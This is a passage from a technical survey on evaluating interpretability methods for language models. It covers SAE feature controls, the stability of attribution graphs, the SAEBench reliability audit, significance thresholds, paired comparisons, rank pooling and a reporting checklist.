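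Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, give an example of features that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions falsely and studied a probe that reads truthfulness from its activations. Using a published SAE, they made two ranked lists of features, one by how closely each feature matched the probe's direction and one by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. In five repetitions, removing these shared features flipped 10.5% of the model's answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features that matched only the probe and 1.0% for random features.

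The random-feature control needs no training, because its features come from the same SAE. But it is easy to beat, because only a small share of an SAE's features are active at any token. A random selection may include none of the active features, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. A stricter control would choose random features that are about as active as the ones being tested.

Partly random SAEs are a more demanding control, but they require training. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE, and they promised to publish their code and trained SAEs. An evaluator under the released-parts rule can use these controls only if the release includes them for the right model and layer. Otherwise, plain neurons chosen with the same selection step as in MIB are a good substitute, though comparing against them tests whether the SAE is useful, not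 whether its training mattered.

### How stable attribution graphs are

An *attribution graph* shows how features in one layer affect those in the next. Researchers use it to trace a computation through a model and to predict the effect of switching a feature off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that these predictions often fail for TopK SAEs because small changes can alter which features are active.

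Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. If switching off an earlier feature raises the third feature's score by 0.2, it overtakes the second. Its value then jumps from 0 to 3.1, while the second's falls from 3.0 to 0. The usual graph predicts no change because it assumes that the same features stay active.

On five pairs of published SAEs for the small Pythia models, switching off one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. For one of these pairs, the usual graph predicted the new feature values with a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li's correction, which uses the predicted scores to choose the active features again, reduced the error to 0.121. On a pair of SAEs that keeps every feature with a positive score,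 the usual graph's error was only 0.075, because features fade in and out gradually. The larger error therefore comes mostly from the cut-off for choosing active features.

The corrected graph predicted the features better but the model's behaviour worse. Li put both graphs' predicted values back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the change in its preference between two verb forms. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features switch on and off, the SAE's approximation changes more than the model's activation does. In the real model, a change in the approximation error cancels the excess, but the graphs don't include this change. The test covers one task on a very small model, but it shows that the graph that predicts features best can differ from the one that predicts behaviour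 best.

Graphs also depend on the SAE's training run. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds and translated between them by writing each feature of one as a combination of a few features of another. The translation reproduced 85% of the first SAE's graph when it could use all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% when it could use just the active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop. Much of what seems to differ between the two graphs is therefore present in both SAEs, but just below the cut-off for being drawn.

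Counting the features that two graphs share would exaggerate their disagreement. Li found that matching features one to one recovered 22% of the complete graph, while matching combinations of features recovered 57%. An evaluator who compares graph methods should use the same SAE for all of them, then repeat the comparison with an SAE from another seed if a release includes one. It is safer to score the graphs by switching off the named features, running the frozen model again and measuring its output. This can also be faster than correcting the graph. For 48 interventions on an A100, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds and Li's corrected graph took 10.3.

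## Whether a difference between two methods is real

The scores of the best circuit methods in MIB often differ by only 0.01. A gap that small could mean that one method is better, or it could disappear when someone repeats the evaluation. To tell which, an evaluator has to know how much scores vary for reasons other than the method.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example | How to measure it |
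|---|---|---|
| The inputs sampled | Another 500 reviews would give another average | Resample the inputs |
| The method's own randomness | LIME removes random parts of the input | Rerun the method on the same inputs with new seeds |
| The evaluation's seed | Random controls, or a classifier trained to score an SAE | Rescore the same explanations with new seeds |
| The training seed of a released part | A second SAE trained on the same data learns partly different features | Compare releases from several seeds, if they exist |

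*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how circuits depend on the inputs by drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement and searching for a circuit using each. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either, so two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges have an overlap of 80/120 = 0.67. The circuits varied a lot on GPT-2 and two small Llama models, partly because a component's effect differs from input to input, even when measured by exact patching. Attribution patching adds further error. Two circuits with low overlap can still have similar faithfulness, so an evaluator should report the spread of both overlap and faithfulness.

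*Certified Circuits* (2026) measures how much the random seed alone changes a method's result. It reran one circuit-finding procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images, and the average overlap was 0.973. The overlap is this high because the procedure leaves out components close to the cut-off. A method that finds the same circuit with every seed can still find a different one on new images.

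The measure of similarity can hide this kind of randomness. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) attributed a wine-quality model's uncertainty to its input features. They computed attributions for many randomly altered copies of the model and took the variance of each feature's score. When they repeated this with new seeds, SHAP's explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 between runs but a rank correlation of only 0.005. Integrated gradients scored above 0.96 on both. This case is extreme because SHAP's sampling noise adds directly to the variance, and they included SHAP expecting it to do badly. Ordinary SHAP attributions are usually more repeatable.

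Outsiders usually can't rerun the training of a released component or of the model itself. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. Attention heads that look at the preceding token appeared at about the same stage of training in every run, but their positions in the network varied more. Variation between runs matters when comparing two SAE designs from one release of each, because the better score may come from a lucky training run. It hardly matters to an auditor explaining one deployed model.

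Results also vary with choices made in the evaluation. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the fill value. Running more seeds would make the ranking under each fill more precise, but it wouldn't help in choosing the fill.

### The SAEBench audit

SAEBench is the standard suite of automatic tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations:

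- Sparse probing tests whether one or a few features can identify a concept, here with five datasets.
- Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on, say, gender when predicting a profession. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
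- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most for one profession. The classifier for that profession should get worse, and those for other professions should not.
- Autointerp is the interpretability score based on a language model's descriptions of features.
- RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact without changing others.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 features, using a different seed each time. Any spread in an evaluation's scores is therefore *reseed noise*. For SCR and TPP, the table gives the number of features the test removes, and the standard setting is 10.

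| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts unchanged | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
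| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |
| TPP, 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features and calculated how closely each SAE's features matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores with 16 features had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with this match, depending on the type of concept. At the standard setting, the correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This test gives only indirect evidence for sae-probes, because Chanin tested ordinary sparse probing instead. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text, so the test could not include them.

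The third check tested whether scores rise as an SAE trains, as a good score should. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed clearly in design or sparsity on activations from Gemma 2 2B, and saved 28 snapshots of each. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when 50 or more features were removed, and SCR fell for two at its standard setting.

Most comparisons in research papers involve SAEs that are much more alike, so Chanin also trained four variants of a single design, each with three training seeds, and split the variation in every score into differences between variants, seeds and snapshots. Chanin counted a metric as distinguishing the variants if differences between them accounted for more than 20% of the variation in its score. Only seven of 34 metrics met this criterion. Four of the seven are basic measures, such as reconstruction error. The other three are sae-probes with one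 feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's score for leaving other facts unchanged.

RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The 20% cut-off comes from a simulation in which every snapshot varied independently, but snapshots from one training run share a seed. For RAVEL, seeds accounted for about as much of the variation as variants did (26% and 25%), and the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20. For the two sae-probes scores, seeds accounted for less than 10%.

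The average rank correlation between the metrics also fell, from 0.44 for the four different SAEs to 0.08 for the four similar ones. Some of this drop is expected, since metrics can't agree on how to rank equally good SAEs. But for someone choosing between similar SAEs, the winner would still depend mostly on the metric.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the audited evaluations. However, sae-probes uses only the SAE's encoder, so it can't detect faults in the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the rows of an SAE's decoder, which ruins its reconstructions, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while RAVEL's fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Someone who wants to edit or steer a model with SAE features therefore also needs a test that uses the decoder.

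### The smallest reliable difference

Reseed noise determines how large the gap between two scores must be to indicate a real difference. Suppose an evaluator runs a test once on each of two SAEs, and each result has variance σ². The difference between the results then has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known exactly, the difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, to be significant at the 5% level.

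With only five runs, the evaluator has an estimate, s, instead of the true σ. Student's t distribution allows for this uncertainty. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Averaging S runs of each SAE reduces the threshold:

$$|\Delta|^{*}_{S} = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

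This gives 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. Chanin's paper gives about 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its own formula and would count too many chance differences as real.

Chanin also tested a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 features. On sae-probes with five features, it averaged 0.806 and the larger one averaged 0.800. For single runs, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008, so a gap of 0.006 would not be reliable. For averages of five runs, it is about 0.003, so the gap is reliable.

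On SCR at its standard setting, the smaller SAE averaged 0.287 and the larger one 0.174. The 0.113 gap is far above the single-run threshold of 3.93 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031, so it would almost certainly appear again in another run. But it is poor evidence that the smaller SAE is better, because SCR did so badly in the other two checks.

Researchers should measure the noise on the SAEs they are comparing. Chanin estimates that it varies up to about twofold between SAEs, but for SCR with 500 features removed, the standard deviation was 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. The threshold also doesn't account for variation between training seeds. Chanin cites work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

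### Paired comparisons, intervals and corrections

Attribution scores often vary more across inputs than for any other reason. Removing a few words changes some predictions greatly and barely affects others, whichever method chose the words. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting one method's score from the other's on each input.

Suppose methods A and B have average comprehensiveness scores of 0.42 and 0.40 on the same 500 inputs. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. Treating them as unrelated samples gives a standard error of

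$$\sqrt{0.20^2/500 + 0.20^2/500} \approx 0.0126$$

The 95% interval for the difference is then 0.02 ± 0.025, which includes zero. The paired differences have a much smaller standard deviation:

$$\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.20^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.20 \times 0.20} \approx 0.089$$

Their standard error is 0.089/√500 ≈ 0.004, so the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.028. The data are the same, but the paired analysis shows that A is better on average.

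These intervals assume that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. A bootstrap interval avoids that assumption. The evaluator draws 500 differences at random, with replacement, from the original 500 and averages them, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the averages. If the inputs come in groups, such as several sentences from one review, the evaluator should draw whole groups, or the interval will be too narrow.

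Six methods give 15 pairs to compare. If the methods were all equally good and the tests independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The difference between A and B is five standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.000001, so it is still significant after the correction. Another pair with a difference of 0.009 and the same standard error has a p-value of about 0.024, which would be significant if it were the only test but isn't after the correction.

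Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The p-value of 0.024 would pass only if at least 13 others had passed before it.

The count of comparisons has to include every score and removal operator the evaluator might use to declare a winner. With three scores and two operators, 15 comparisons become 90. Choosing one main score before seeing any results reduces the count.

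These intervals account only for the choice of inputs. If SHAP uses the same random background sample for every input, an unlucky sample affects all 500 scores, and adding inputs won't average out the error. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison with several background samples.

### Consistency from one input to the next

A method with the best average may still lose on many inputs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods:

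$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an alpha of 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones.

Tomsett and colleagues scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using AOPC and a correlation-based score. They used alpha to measure how consistently the methods ranked from image to image. The highest alpha was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often require. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the real methods. The average scores had very narrow confidence intervals even though the results varied greatly between images. The results also depended on the order in which pixels were removed. The edge detector, which ignores the model, was among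 the best when the least important pixels were removed first.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to which method will do better on a new image. They are right about single images, but the average ranking can still be correct when alpha is low. If one of two methods wins on a share p of many images, alpha is (2p − 1)². A method that wins on 55% of 10,000 images is almost certainly better on average, yet alpha is only 0.01. Even when a method wins on 90%, alpha is 0.64, just below the usual threshold. The share of inputs on which each method wins is easier to interpret than alpha, and someone who has to explain individual loan decisions needs it alongside the average.

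The later paper *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) found higher values in some settings. It combines four photographs into one picture, two of them from the target class, and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on those two. For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars, and 0.71 across all the ImageNet classes. For the older VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. Alpha depends on which methods are compared, as with Tomsett's edge detector. This comparison includes B-cos, which explains a specially built network and may be easy to rank consistently because it differs so much from the other methods.

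*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the model is trained, which doesn't help when the model is frozen.

Schiller and colleagues report the newest figures, which are also mixed. On the wine data, the average rank correlation between samples was 0.77 for a score of how concentrated an explanation is, but 0.14 for a score of how stable it is under small input changes. Two scores meant to measure the same property had a correlation near zero. These results concern explanations of uncertainty, so they are only suggestive for ordinary attributions.

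### Empty cells

Missing results can reverse a ranking even when every available score is exact:

| Method | Easy task | Hard task | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Method A has the higher average, although method B won the only task that both completed. Missing results in the BlackboxNLP shared task could also make average scores misleading.

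*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes filling such gaps with ranks instead of scores. For each task, every complete ranking that fits the available results counts equally. If one of three methods has no result, there are three such rankings, because that method could be first, second or third. It therefore beats the better of the other two in one of the three rankings and the worse in two. In the table above, B gets 1 point for winning the easy task and half a point for the hard one, where either order is possible, so B wins by 1.5 to 0.5.

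Giving a method half a point where it has no result is much better than averaging whatever scores exist, but it assumes that the missing result tells us nothing about the method's performance. Half a point is reasonable if method A's developers never tried the hard task, but generous if A ran out of memory or crashed on long inputs. Filled-in ranks are therefore best used to check the ranking from the shared cells.

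### Pooling ranks across metrics

Evaluators also pool ranks to combine metrics into one result. Averaging the raw scores would make little sense, because infidelity has no upper limit while a win rate can't exceed 100%. The Borda count instead gives each method a point for every method it beats on each metric, then adds up the points.

Under this scoring, though, adding a third method can reverse the order of the first two even when their own results haven't changed. Suppose A beats B on three of five metrics, so A wins by 3 points to 2. The evaluator then adds a third method, C. On the first three metrics the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. A now has 3 × 2 = 6 points and B has 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B moves into first place.

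Ranks also ignore the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3. And a metric included in several near-identical versions gets extra weight. Of the 34 SAEBench metrics in Chanin's analysis of similar SAEs, 14 are versions of SCR or TPP, so an average over all 34 would give 41% of the weight to the two evaluations that failed the audit.

A more basic problem with pooling ranks from different metrics is that the metrics may test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue about sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If so, the pooled rank doesn't test any one claim. Pooling a single metric's results across datasets or random seeds is easier to defend. An evaluator who pools different metrics should leave out unreliable ones, count each family of metrics once and also publish the separate rankings.

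### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, built around assumptions such as the reference, the path and the treatment of absent features. Méloux and colleagues ask circuit researchers to resample their inputs and report the stability of the result as a matter of routine. For a comparison of methods on a frozen model, a report should state:

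- the target score, reference input, unit and treatment of signs, and the assumptions above for each method;
- the exact versions of the model and of every learned part, and how many training seeds of each part the evaluator tested;
- how the evaluator chose the inputs, how many there were and which ones dropped out;
- every score, removal operator and setting the evaluator tried, and which score was the main one before any results were in;
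- the number of seeds for each method and for the evaluation, with the spread between them;
- the score of the random controls;
- the paired difference between methods with its interval, the share of inputs on which each method won, and the number of comparisons behind any correction;
- every empty cell and the reason for it.

The evaluator should also publish the code and the score of every method on every input. Averages alone don't allow a paired test. With the individual scores, someone who develops a new method can run it on the same inputs and make a paired comparison with the old ones without rerunning them.
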